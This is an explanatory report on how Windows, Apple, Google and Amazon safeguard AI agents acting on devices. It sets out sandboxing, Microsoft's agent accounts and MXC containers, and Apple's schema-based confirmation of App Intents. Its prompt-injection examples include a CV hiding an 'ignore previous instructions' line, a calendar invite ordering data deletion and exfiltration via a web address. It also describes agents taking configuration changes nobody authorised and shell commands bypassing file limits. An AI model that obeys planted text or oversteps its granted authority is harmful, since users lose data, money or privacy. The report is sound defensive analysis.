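# Operating-system and voice-assistant safeguards for AI agents that act on devices

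## How agents act on a device and where a safeguard can sit

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions for a user. Agents now run on personal computers, phones and smart speakers, where they open apps, change files, send messages and make bookings. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so the companies that make operating systems and voice assistants put safeguards between an agent and its actions. Microsoft has built them for Windows, Apple for its phones and computers, Google for Android phones with the Gemini assistant, and Amazon for its voice assistant Alexa+.

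An operating system is the software that starts a device's programs and controls which files, hardware and network connections they can use. It can impose limits on a program whether or not the program's developer wants them. Apps and online services also have their own safeguards, and people who build these systems disagree about which kind is more reliable. Much of the disagreement stems from how agents carry out actions.

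### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, explains to developers that a model can propose a command, but another program has to run it and pass the result back. An agent therefore has two parts, the model and an ordinary program around it that carries out the actions.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows one request through this arrangement. A user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The agent's program adds context to the user's request and sends both to the model. The context consists of the earlier conversation, stored notes such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools, here a weather service and a spreadsheet writer. The model replies with a structured request to call the weather service. The program makes the call, adds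 the forecast to the earlier text, and sends everything back to the model, which then requests a new file. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or when the program reaches a maximum number of steps, and the user then gets a reply.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a documentation page for its Claude models, uses the name "agent loop" for the repeated part, which runs without user input. The user may see nothing between the request and the result unless a safeguard interrupts. The forecast, which came from someone else's server, is now in the same text as the user's request.

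A side effect is a lasting change that an agent's action causes, such as writing a file, deleting data, sending a message or spending money. Fetching a forecast has no side effect because it changes nothing on the device. Most safeguards exist because of side effects.

### Three ways of acting

An agent can call a declared function, operate the screen, or run code.

A declared function is an operation that an app or service publishes for other software to use, with a name, a description and a fixed set of inputs. The model picks the function and fills in the inputs. Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, gives the example of an invented app for tea drinkers whose agent can order tea, post to a public feed or delete a photo. These functions could lose money, leak information and lose data, respectively. Because each function has a name, a developer can attach a rule to it in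 advance.

In screen automation, the agent operates an app through its visible interface by reading the screen, tapping and typing. In an example from OpenAI's *Computer use*, the model searches for penguins by returning a click at a point 405 pixels across and 157 down, followed by the word "penguin". The agent's program performs both actions and sends back a new screenshot. The click does not indicate whether the button at that point reads "Search" or "Pay now".

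When an agent runs code, the model writes a script or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and the agent's program executes it. One script can contain many actions, with loops and conditions. It can also access anything the program running it can access, whereas a declared function does only what its developer wrote it to do.

Agents mix these methods. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude tries the most precise tool available first. It starts with a declared function if the service offers one through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, then tries a shell command, then a browser. Screen control, "the broadest and slowest" method, comes last and is for apps that nothing else can reach. Anthropic also warns that screen control happens on the user's real desktop, while shell commands can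 run inside a restricted environment. The methods can also overlap. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends code that moves the mouse and presses the keys. A rule about declared functions doesn't restrict such a script, so a safeguard has to cover every method the agent can use.

### What an operating system keeps apart

Operating systems had to separate programs and people from one another long before agents existed, and the safeguards for agents reuse the same parts.

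A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes cannot ordinarily read. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, handles each process's requests to open a file or a network connection. A user account is an identity to which the system assigns rights. Each file has permissions that determine which accounts may read or change it. A session begins when a user logs on and includes that user's desktop and running programs. One machine can run several sessions at once.

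A sandbox gives a process less access than its user account would allow. According to Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox*, a sandboxed app gets its own folder, cannot freely access the rest of the user's home folder, and has limited use of the network and hardware. App Sandbox also forbids the accessibility interfaces that assistive software uses to operate other apps. A screen-operating agent on a Mac needs the accessibility permission to click and type, so App Sandbox does not suit an agent that must operate other developers' apps.

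Microsoft classes some of these separations as security boundaries in its servicing criteria for Windows, which define a boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. If someone reports a flaw that lets software cross a boundary, and the flaw is serious enough, Microsoft intends to fix it with a security update. The separations between processes, between user accounts, between sessions, and between ordinary programs and the kernel all qualify. The AppContainer sandbox is also a boundary but Windows Server Containers are not, so a feature's name is not a reliable guide. Microsoft also intends to fix flaws in some security features that are not boundaries, such as BitLocker disk encryption. It makes no such commitment for what it calls defense-in-depth features, which add protection but have known limits, and by default it does not issue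 a security update when someone finds a way around one.

### Why a program has its user's authority

User accounts protect people from each other. They do much less to protect a person from the programs that person runs.

Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains that when someone logs on, Windows creates an access token that records the account's identity, groups and privileges. Every process that runs on that person's behalf gets a copy, which the system checks by default when the process tries to open a file or do anything else that needs permission. A game therefore runs with the same identity as a tax program started by the same person, and is allowed to delete the tax records if that person is. The usual name for this is ambient authority, which *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) defines as the credentials and permissions automatically available where a program runs.

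A desktop program has nearly all of the user's authority, with some exceptions. Windows lets developers create restricted tokens, and macOS asks the user before a program may record the screen or control other apps. Phones depart further from the desktop pattern. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, Android gives each app its own user ID, so the kernel treats two apps on one phone roughly as an older system would treat two people, and neither can read the other's data by default. Escaping the sandbox generally requires a flaw in the kernel, though the project does not call the sandbox invulnerable.

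Ambient authority was tolerable for a word processor because its developers decided in advance what it would do with the user's files, whereas an agent decides as it runs. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write software on developers' machines. They found that by default whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether the output follows from the user's request, a web page or a downloaded extension. Sandboxes and approval prompts can narrow that authority at the agent's boundary, but inside the agent there is no lower level of privilege for text from untrusted sources.

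### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. An attacker plants text in a message, file or web page that the agent reads, and the model treats the text as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's computer. On a device, planted text might change an action's input, so that a message goes to the wrong person, or make the model choose a different action.

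David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article to discourage people from equating prompt injection with SQL injection, a similar attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers largely solved SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database could never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should limit what a system can do when an attack succeeds.

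The damage follows a pattern that the programmer Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Many customers shared a computer with a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, and the debugging output replaced the bills.

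Every check in that story worked, but the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's request, and could not indicate which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the bills.

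Li and colleagues regard an agent under prompt injection as a confused deputy in the original sense. A stranger who emails malicious instructions cannot delete the user's photos, but the agent that reads the email can, and the operating system receives the request from a program that is authorized to make it. Guidance from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies also includes a confused-deputy scenario, as TechInformed reported. An agent is harder to repair than Hardy's compiler because the compiler's two sources of authority were distinct in its code, whereas a model receives the user's words and the attacker's as one text. David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason. He cites a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing text from some party, the system should give it no more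 privileges than that party has. If followed strictly, this rule would prevent an agent that reads incoming mail from doing much of what people want it to do with their mail.

### Five places for a safeguard

Between the user's request and its effect in the world, a designer can put a check in any of five places.

1. The model. Developers can train it to rank the user's instructions above text in documents, or mark untrusted text with special delimiters. These measures lower the odds of a successful injection without ruling it out.
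2. The agent's own program. It receives every action the model proposes, and can refuse one or stop to ask the user. It protects only against that one agent's mistakes, and only if its developer wrote the check well.
3. The operating system. It can confine the agent's processes, or put its own question to the user before it passes an action on to an app.
4. The receiving app. A photo app can tell a private picture from one in a shared album, which the operating system may be unable to do.
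5. The online service. A bank or a shop can refuse or delay an order on its own servers, wherever the order came from.

Checks in the receiving app or the online service are app-side safeguards.

Li and colleagues compare defences by an old standard for access checks: a check must run every time, what it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough for someone to verify. Rules written into the model's instructions fail all three requirements because the model may ignore them and injected text may override them. A check outside the model can meet the standard, but its position alone doesn't guarantee this. When the researchers tested three coding agents, the file-editing tool refused to write to a forbidden location, but a shell command then wrote there. Pirch and colleagues similarly say that sandboxes protect fully only if they control every relevant effect.

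*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives responsibility for isolating agents, one form of outside check, to whoever controls the product. That is the developer if the product is its own, and otherwise the organisation deploying it and the cloud platform. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox at all. The evidence for this is anecdotal, but it suggests that leaving isolation to users has not worked well, and it favours protection that is already on when the device arrives.

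### Containment, confirmation, authentication and undo

These four kinds of protection often appear together, and they fail in different ways.

Containment limits what an agent can reach. The limits are enforced outside the agent, so they hold whatever the model decides. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) starts from the principle that agents are open to attack like any other software, so their actions "must be able to be contained". Containment works without judging individual actions, so an agent with permission to tidy the Documents folder can also delete everything in it.

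Confirmation is a question the user must answer before a particular action goes ahead. OpenAI advises it for purchases, destructive changes and sending data, and counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it. Confirmation lets the user stop an action they may know is wrong, provided they read the question and it describes the action truthfully. Microsoft does not treat User Account Control, the Windows consent prompt, as a security boundary. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, an older page, does not count ways around that prompt as vulnerabilities.

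Authentication uses a password, a fingerprint or an unlocked screen to establish who is present. It stops a thief from giving orders to an assistant on a locked phone, which is why Apple tells developers to require unlocking before risky actions. Authentication does little against prompt injection, because the rightful user has usually unlocked the device already.

After a mistaken deletion, undo lets the user easily restore what was lost, provided the app kept a copy and the user notices in time. For that reason, Apple treats deletion without undo as riskier than deletion with it. If an agent sends a message by mistake, undo cannot reverse the disclosure once the recipient has read it.

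### The question of robustness

A safeguard is robust if it still prevents or limits harm when the model has followed an attacker's instructions, an app's developer has been careless, or the user is not paying attention. Whether operating-system limits are more robust than app-side safeguards depends on which agents those limits cover, what happens when an agent is deceived, whether the system can recognise a harmful action, and whether people notice what they approve.

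There are five competing approaches to safeguarding agents that act on devices. Microsoft contains the agent on Windows to limit what it can reach if it is deceived. Apple has apps declare their actions so that the operating system can judge the risk of each and ask the user when it is high. Google lets Gemini operate Android apps through the screen while the user supervises. Amazon has Alexa+ ask the user in conversation to confirm an action before it goes ahead. The fifth approach leaves the decision to the app or service that carries out the action, on the grounds that it has the best information about what the action will do.

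## The case for containing the agent: Windows agent accounts and execution containers

Microsoft's approach on Windows is to set limits in advance on what an agent can reach and have the operating system enforce them. In late 2025 the company previewed the agent workspace, which gave an agent its own Windows account and desktop. In 2026 it released Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software layer that runs an agent, or only the code an agent writes, under declared limits on files and network connections.

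### Why the limits come from outside the agent

In *Microsoft Execution Containers*, its announcement of the general release of MXC on 7 October 2026, Microsoft wrote that an agent "cannot be its own security authority". It argued that the developer or the organisation using the agent has to set the agent's limits, and that something independent of the agent has to enforce them.

The announcement gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the site's source files and run the tools that build and test the site. It may also need to read the live server's configuration to see how the site runs there, but it should not change it. The agent might decide that changing the configuration is the fastest way to finish the job, even though this could break the live site. If the developer has declared the configuration read-only, the operating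 system refuses the change, whether the attempt came from the model's plan, a script the model wrote, a plugin or a tool.

This example involves no attacker. The user made an honest request and the model found a sensible way to fulfil it, but the developer had never meant to give the model that much authority. Microsoft's case for containment therefore applies even without prompt injection. It also covers prompt injection, because the change would fail in the same way if planted text had suggested it.

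Any rule that an agent applies to itself depends on the same model whose output is in doubt. Agents that write code pose a further difficulty because they often generate complex new code for each prompt, as Microsoft points out in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). Nobody can review that code before the product ships, but a developer can still list the files and network destinations that a task requires, because these change much less than the code does. Probably the best argument for containment is that it lets a developer restrict behaviour that nobody can predict.

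Containment also reduces the number of questions an agent has to ask. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a trade-off Microsoft faced with Azure SRE Agent, an agent for its cloud service. Human review made the agent safer but limited what it could do alone, while permanent credentials let it work alone but increased the risk. Microsoft therefore moved control out of the model and into the software environment around it. The October announcement describes a similar dilemma for Windows customers, who could give agents unrestricted access and accept the risk, or block them and lose the benefit.

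All of this assumes that someone can write good limits, which is harder than it looks in the website example. Server configuration often contains passwords. An agent that can read it and connect to any address on the internet could send those passwords to a stranger without changing a file, so the file and network limits have to be chosen together. The agent also needs full access to the website's own files to do its job, so the limits don't stop it from making a bad change to them.

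### A separate account and desktop

Microsoft announced the agent workspace on 16 October 2025 in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, an experimental part of the Copilot assistant that works by screen automation. Windows Insiders, who test unreleased versions of Windows, began to receive Copilot Actions on 17 November. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) suggested using it to sort holiday photos, organise the Downloads folder, convert files or extract information from a PDF.

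The agent account addresses the problem of ambient authority by running Copilot Actions and the apps it operates under a separate account instead of the user's own. This is a standard account without administrator rights. If the agent tries to open one of the user's files, Windows checks the file's permissions and refuses unless they allow the agent's account. Windows has made such checks for decades, but it now checks the agent separately from the user. Microsoft compares giving an agent access to sharing files with a relative or colleague who uses the same computer. Separate accounts also let Windows distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

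The agent works in its own session with its own desktop, so it can click and type while the person uses the computer for something else. It has only a limited view of what the person is doing. A full virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, would also keep the two apart, but Microsoft chose a session because it is more efficient for common operations. Windows treats the agent much like a second user, so shutting down the computer during a Copilot Actions conversation might bring up a warning that someone else is still using it.

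Microsoft said in October 2025 that it had built the workspace on recognised security boundaries and would defend them under its servicing criteria for Windows. A flaw that let an agent cross from its session into the user's could therefore qualify for a security update. This is a good reason to prefer an agent account to a rule inside the agent's own program.

The feature was off by default, and only an administrator of the computer could turn it on. Doing so enabled it for every user of that computer, including other administrators. The setting allowed Windows to create agent accounts and workspaces, which agents such as Copilot Actions could then use, but it contained no AI itself. Microsoft also required agents that integrate with Windows to carry a digital signature from a trusted source, so that it could block malicious or badly behaved agents.

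### What the agent could reach

The agent account had access to six folders in the user's Windows profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on let an agent read and change files in all six when it needed them. A user who didn't want to allow this had to turn the whole feature off.

By 5 December 2025, Microsoft had added finer control in newer preview builds. Windows asks the user by default when an agent requests access to these folders, and each agent has a settings page where the user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". Microsoft describes the choices as applying to all six folders as a group, so someone who wants help with holiday photos would have to give the agent access to Documents as well.

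The agent could not access the rest of the profile unless the user authorised it. The rest of the profile includes the hidden folder where browsers and other programs keep their data, so the agent had less access than almost any ordinary desktop program. But most people keep the files they would least like to lose in the six folders the agent could access.

Whatever the user chose for those folders, an agent could still use any app installed for all users of the computer. To prevent this, someone had to install apps only for particular users or specifically for agents. The agent could also open any folder that all authenticated users could access, such as the public profile that people on one computer use to share files. Microsoft's help page for the workspace describes no limit on network connections. A deceived agent with access to Documents might therefore have been able to copy files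 to an outside server without crossing any boundary that Microsoft had promised to defend.

Agents can also reach apps through agent connectors, which are Model Context Protocol servers that offer the functions of a Windows app or system tool to an agent. Developers register connectors in the Windows On-Device Registry, which lets Windows control who uses them. Since the December update, registered connectors run inside the agent workspace by default, and Windows asks for permission before agents can run them. If a connector ran under the user's own account instead, it could open files that the agent account could not, and a deceived agent could get it to open them, a problem known as the confused deputy.

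### The dispute over the 2025 warning

Microsoft published the preview with a warning that models may produce unexpected output and that prompt injection could make an agent leak data or install malware. The help page recommended that people understand the security implications before enabling an agent.

Dan Goodin reported in Ars Technica in November 2025 that security specialists criticized the warning and compared it with Microsoft's old ones about macros, the small programs inside Office documents. People kept enabling macros for decades despite those warnings, which let attackers keep using them to spread malware. The critics doubted that ordinary users could act on the advice, because a person can't tell which web page or document contains planted text. Earlence Fernandes, who studies AI security at the University of California, San Diego, also doubted the value of permission prompts,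 since people may not understand them or may get used to clicking yes. Microsoft replied that the feature was experimental and off by default, and that companies' administrators could control whether it was available.

That reply deals with the complaint that Microsoft was forcing a risky feature on people, but it offers little to someone who has chosen to turn the feature on. The agent account protected that person. Malware that the agent ran would have had no administrator rights and no access to most of the user's profile, though it could still have read or damaged files in the six folders if the agent had access to them. The agent could also have left a harmful program on the user's desktop, which would have run with the user's own authority if the user later opened it. The critics were right that the warning was a poor safeguard, but they had a weaker case against containment, which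 Microsoft offered because it expected some attacks to succeed.

### How MXC enforces a declared policy

In the agent workspace, Microsoft chose the folders and the user answered a question about them, whereas in MXC a developer or a company's administrator writes the limits for a particular job.

A short configuration file sets the limits. Microsoft develops MXC in a public repository, which sorts the settings into file, network and interface groups. The file settings list the paths a program may only read and those it may also change. The network settings control outgoing connections, and the interface settings control access to the clipboard and the display. One example in the repository runs a one-line Python program that can read the installed tools and write temporary files but cannot use the network. MXC stops the program after 30 seconds.

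An app that uses MXC supplies the policy and the command to run. MXC then selects a container, which here means any of several ways an operating system can restrict a running program, and starts the command inside it. The command cannot open files that the policy does not allow. The contained program has no control over the policy, so code that the model writes cannot give itself more access. MXC also works on Linux and macOS, where it uses those systems' own sandboxes.

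Developers can contain a whole agent or only part of one, such as a plugin, a tool or the code that the model generates, but MXC does not restrict whatever runs outside the container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session while its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. The agent's main program therefore keeps the user's authority. If that program has a built-in file editor and the developer leaves it outside the container, the container's policy does not apply to that editor. Li and colleagues found the reverse gap, in which the file editor was restricted but the shell was not.

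Microsoft's demonstrations illustrate the kind of work that suits MXC. In one, the coding service Replit builds a file-cleanup app from a folder the user selected. In another, Sai, an agent from Simular, runs shell commands that can write only within an allowed workspace.

A developer may not know in advance which files a tool needs, and the tool will fail if the policy omits one. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of online notes about the software, describes an audit mode that runs a tool, records what it touches and writes a policy from the record. The sandbox is off during that run, so Microsoft tells developers never to use the mode on code they do not trust. Because the policy is based on one run, an agent that works differently the next day may need something the policy does not allow, and the developer then has to decide whether to widen it.

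### Kinds of isolation and their release status

MXC covers several kinds of container that separate an agent from the user to different degrees. Microsoft also includes Windows 365 for Agents among its containment options, although that service runs agents on separate computers in the cloud and MXC does not yet control it.

| Kind | Where the agent or its code runs | Use that Microsoft suggests | Last reported status |
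|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | In a restricted process within the user's session | Code that a model has just written | Generally available, October 2026 |
| Session isolation | In a separate session under a separate account | Long tasks alongside the user's own work | Experimental, August 2026 |
| Micro-VM | In a small virtual machine that the hardware helps to separate | Sensitive data or untrusted outside code | Experimental, October 2026 |
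| Windows 365 for Agents | On a Windows computer in the cloud | Companies with many agents | Generally available, June 2026 |

Process isolation is the lightest kind and starts quickly, which matters to a programmer who runs a coding agent's output many times an hour. On Windows it builds on the AppContainer sandbox. The contained code still runs in the user's environment, so Microsoft offers session isolation for agents that need many long-running processes or a desktop of their own.

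Like the agent workspace, session isolation gives the agent an account separate from the user's. The agent can't access the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard or mouse, so it can't put a fake window in front of the user or type into the user's apps. Process isolation doesn't provide this separation by itself, although a policy can restrict the clipboard and the display.

Microsoft treats identity as separate from containment. In its June 2026 plan, Windows assigns each isolated session a local identity, or one from Entra, Microsoft's account service for organisations, and attributes all activity in the container to that identity. If a file disappears, an investigator can tell whether the person or the agent deleted it. The identity also lets an organisation give an agent different permissions from its user's, or cut off the agent while the person keeps working, though identity alone does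 not prevent deletions.

#### From preview to general availability

Microsoft introduced MXC as an early preview on 2 June 2026 at Build, its annual developer conference. According to Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026), process and session isolation were to reach Windows Insiders soon afterwards. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal, had already adopted process isolation.

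Microsoft was more cautious in the repository than at the conference. It warned there that some of the policies it generated were "overly permissive" and that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. In June, the Windows version could not block outgoing connections or filter them by host, and developers could not specify particular paths to deny. Process containers were still classed as stable, so developers could use them without switching on an experimental mode. Session isolation required that mode and an Insider Preview build of Windows. An August copy of the repository's front page still listed session isolation as experimental and still included the warning.

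The *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* notes record that Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October. Microsoft released the first stable version of MXC the next day, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported that MXC was generally available on Windows 11. By then, developers could deny access to particular paths on Windows. GitHub also made Copilot's local sandboxing, which uses MXC, generally available on 7 October.

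Removing the warning does not amount to a promise to repair every flaw. A way of breaking out of AppContainer should qualify for a security update, but an overly permissive policy is a different kind of fault, because Windows works as designed when the contained program does harm that the policy allows. The notes report no observed change in the containers themselves when the warning was removed, and recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker. GitHub likewise describes its use of MXC as lighter-weight isolation.

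Independent developers were divided in October. The same notes summarise a discussion on the forum Hacker News, where one commenter had almost no confidence in the code because its documentation seemed to have been written by a language model told to make things work at all costs. Another valued MXC because sandboxes are hard to set up consistently across operating systems, and developers who try it alone are likely to make mistakes. Simon Willison observed that a common layer over different technologies can offer only the features they all support. On macOS, for example, MXC could not restrict connections by host name. These were first impressions, and nobody in the discussion backed them with a systematic test.

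Session isolation with a desktop matters most for screen automation, because an agent that clicks and types needs a screen. In June Microsoft said that its first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which can run programs in the background but have no desktop to operate, and that more would come later. It is unclear whether sessions with a desktop have arrived since. *Build and run agents locally on Windows* lists session containers as an option but doesn't give their release status. A developer can rely on the October release to contain an agent's code and commands, but public evidence doesn't yet show that it can be relied on to give a screen-operating agent its own desktop.

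Management features have also lagged behind containment. In October Microsoft was still promising that Entra would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from a user's, and its platform page still describes the feature in the future tense. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that policies for companies to control process containers through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, were also coming "soon". Microsoft plans to add micro-VMs because it wants a stronger barrier against models that are learning to escape from sandboxes.

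#### What became of the agent workspace

The agent workspace had no comparable release. In January 2026, Windows Latest (2026) reported a post in which Microsoft was still promoting the workspace to developers as part of Windows' support for agents. Five months later, *Windows platform security for AI agents* did not mention it, although session isolation has much the same design. Microsoft may have carried the idea over into MXC, but it has not clearly said that MXC replaces the workspace.

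Copilot Actions on Windows is probably gone, at least in its original form. It belonged to Copilot Labs, Microsoft's programme for early AI features. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, the company is closing Copilot Labs as it moves accounts to a new version of Copilot, a process that began on 18 August 2026. Users can no longer open the Labs experiments after their accounts move. The FAQ does not name Copilot Actions, and Microsoft expects to offer some early features through other programmes. The agent workspace was a Windows setting, not a Labs experiment, so the closure doesn't determine whether it will continue, but the workspace has probably lost the agent for which Microsoft first built it.

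### Microsoft's principles and what it has shipped

In October 2025 Microsoft published principles that agents would have to meet to use the new Windows features. It has made uneven progress on them. It has made the most progress on giving agents a distinct account, which the agent workspace included from the start and MXC's isolated sessions also use. Copilot Actions let users watch its progress and take over, as Microsoft had said agents should.

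Windows has a mixed record on least privilege. Microsoft's standard is that an agent's permissions should be "granular, specific and time bound", and that an agent should receive only what the user explicitly allows. The first preview fell short because turning on one setting opened six folders. The permission prompt in the December builds is an improvement, but its "Allow always" option has no time limit. MXC comes much closer to the standard. A developer can permit reading in one folder and writing in another, and the permission applies to a particular run. However, the developer decides how narrow the limits are, and Microsoft's own generated policies were too broad during the preview.

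Microsoft also wrote that agents must keep logs and that Windows should be able to verify an agent's actions with a tamper-evident audit log, which shows whether anyone has altered it. Such a log would matter after an attack, because a deceived agent might try to erase the traces. Microsoft called the agent workspace auditable when it began the rollout and promised full auditability for isolated sessions in MXC. The MXC repository documents diagnostic logs and a connection to Windows' event-tracing system. None of these descriptions explains how Windows would detect an altered record, so the tamper-evident log still appears to be a goal.

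The widest gap concerns approval. One goal on the workspace's help page is that users approve every request for their data and every action taken, but Copilot Actions never worked that way. Microsoft said only that the agent "may request" further approval when a sensitive action or an important decision came up. Requiring approval for every action would have made the agent nearly useless, since sorting a folder of photos can take hundreds of actions. With MXC, Microsoft no longer presents approval as a general rule. Microsoft writes on its platform page that human confirmation "can remain part of the workflow for sensitive actions", which leaves each agent's developer to decide which actions are sensitive and whether to ask.

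## The case for having the operating system confirm declared actions: Apple's App Intents

Microsoft leaves each agent's developer to decide which actions need the user's confirmation, while Apple assigns much of that decision to the operating system. If apps declare their actions in a format the system recognizes, the system can assess the risk of each action and, when the risk is high, ask the user to confirm it before any of the app's code runs. Apple presented this design to developers in June 2026, together with Siri AI, a version of its assistant that uses a language model to choose actions in apps.

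### How an app declares an action

An App Intent is an action that an app on Apple's systems declares so that Siri, the Shortcuts app and other system features can call it. Apple's developer reference page *AppIntent* gives the example of an app that sells vinyl records. The developer writes a title ("Order Album"), a description, an input for the album's name, and the code that places the order. Before running that code, the system works out the album's name from the conversation or asks the user for it.

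The developer writes the title and description, so they are a poor basis for judging risk. A schema, which is Apple's predefined description of a kind of action, is a better one. An App Intent can adopt a schema by supplying the inputs it requires. Loose Leaf, the tea app in Apple's talk, has an intent for deleting photos that adopts a schema called deleteAssets. This lets Siri's model use the intent as a tool. Unlike a click at a point on the screen, the schema also identifies the action to the operating system as deleting photos, whatever the developer named the intent.

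The case for Apple's design is that the operating system can ask the user a question before an action runs. The model picks an intent and fills in its inputs, but the operating system starts the app's code. Apple tells developers that they "don't have to do anything extra" to get this check after adopting a schema. A small app whose developer has never heard of prompt injection gets the same check as a large one. This is an advantage over asking thousands of developers to write their own checks, but it relies on each of them choosing the right schema and writing code that does what the schema describes.

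### What Apple expects attackers to do

Apple advises developers to start from what an attacker might want from their app, which may hold private data, move money, use the microphone or control a physical device. Loose Leaf's new feature for organising a tea party gives an attacker several openings, because its agent finds a good time in the user's calendar, decides which friends to invite, chooses teas from their profiles and orders them.

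To help the user with a party, the agent reads the developer's instructions, the user's request, past orders, saved recipes, the calendar and a feed of friends' posts. Apple's rule of thumb is to distrust content from outside sources. This applies to the calendar, because anyone can send the user an invitation, and to the feed, because a "friend" can post anything there. An attacker could send an invitation containing an instruction to delete the user's data, and the user's request for help with a party would trigger the attack.

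Apple names two effects that planted text can have on an action. Data poisoning changes the action's inputs, as when a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. Action poisoning changes which action runs. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, but the model instead opens a web page with the email's text appended to the address, which sends the text to whoever runs the site.

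Someone who asked for a summary has good reason to refuse if the system asks whether to open a strange web page. But someone who wanted to send a message expects to be asked about sending it, so under data poisoning the recipient's name may be the only clue that something is wrong. To be useful, a confirmation question therefore has to show an action's inputs as well as its name.

Apple also borrows Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together put a user in the most danger: an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Apple widens the last condition to include any side effect, because a deletion does harm even if nothing leaves the phone.

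Much of Apple's privacy engineering protects user data from exposure, rather than from misuse by the assistant. Siri AI sends work that is too large for the device to the Private Cloud Compute servers. In Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, engineers described how outsiders can verify that these servers do not keep a user's data or show it to Apple. But a model running on a perfectly private server can still follow instructions in a malicious calendar invitation. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out that encryption cannot stop an assistant from misusing access it already has.

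### Deterministic and probabilistic safeguards

Apple describes prompt injection as an active area of research and does not claim to have solved it. To reduce the risk, it recommends both deterministic safeguards, which do the same thing every time their conditions arise, whatever the model outputs, and probabilistic safeguards, which only make a bad outcome less likely. Apple wants developers to use deterministic safeguards as their baseline because the guarantees are easier to audit and reason about.

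Apple's main example of a probabilistic safeguard is spotlighting, which means putting markers around untrusted text. An attacker can word the planted text to cancel the markers' effect, and nobody can list in advance every wording that would work. Tests can measure how often one set of attacks succeeds against one model, but the result may not hold for the next model or a more inventive attacker. Apple still recommends spotlighting because some models may follow the markers more reliably than others.

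A rule that blocks a purchase until the user agrees is easier to check, because an auditor can read the code and look for any path to the purchase that bypasses the rule. Apple provides hooks for such rules to developers who build their own agents. It also suggests redaction, which removes personal details from the text before the model receives it, so the model can't leak them.

Siri AI combines both kinds. Apple's engineers named confirmation prompts as a deterministic part of its defences and spotlighting as a probabilistic part. However, "deterministic" describes only what happens after Siri asks for confirmation, when the app's code never runs if the user declines. Before that, the system has to decide whether to ask, and Apple has described this decision only in outline, without specifying whether fixed rules or another model makes it. Apple's argument from auditability supports blocking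 an action until the user confirms it much better than it supports the system's choice of which actions need confirmation.

### Two ways to ask the user

Apple's systems have two mechanisms for confirming an App Intent, which are easy to confuse because both show the user a similar question.

Since iOS 16 and macOS 13, developers have been able to call a method named requestConfirmation inside an intent's code. Apple's documentation page *requestConfirmation()* advises calling it before any work that "might be destructive or unsafe". The call makes the system show a prompt. If the user agrees, the code continues. If they cancel, the method produces an error, which normally ends the action. This is an app-side safeguard because the developer decides whether and when the system shows the prompt.

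An app can include information in the confirmation question that the operating system lacks. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer wanted Siri to warn users who asked to prune old database caches that this would delete 42 entries, a count only the app can make. But the method gives no protection if the developer forgets to call it or calls it after the deletion.

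The mechanism Apple described in June 2026 does not require the app to call requestConfirmation. An intent that adopts a schema inherits data about its risk, and the operating system combines this data with the device's current state to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. The system asks before the app's code starts, so a badly placed line in that code cannot bypass it. An intent without a schema does not inherit the risk data, and the Apple engineer in the forum thread told developers to use requestConfirmation for such intents.

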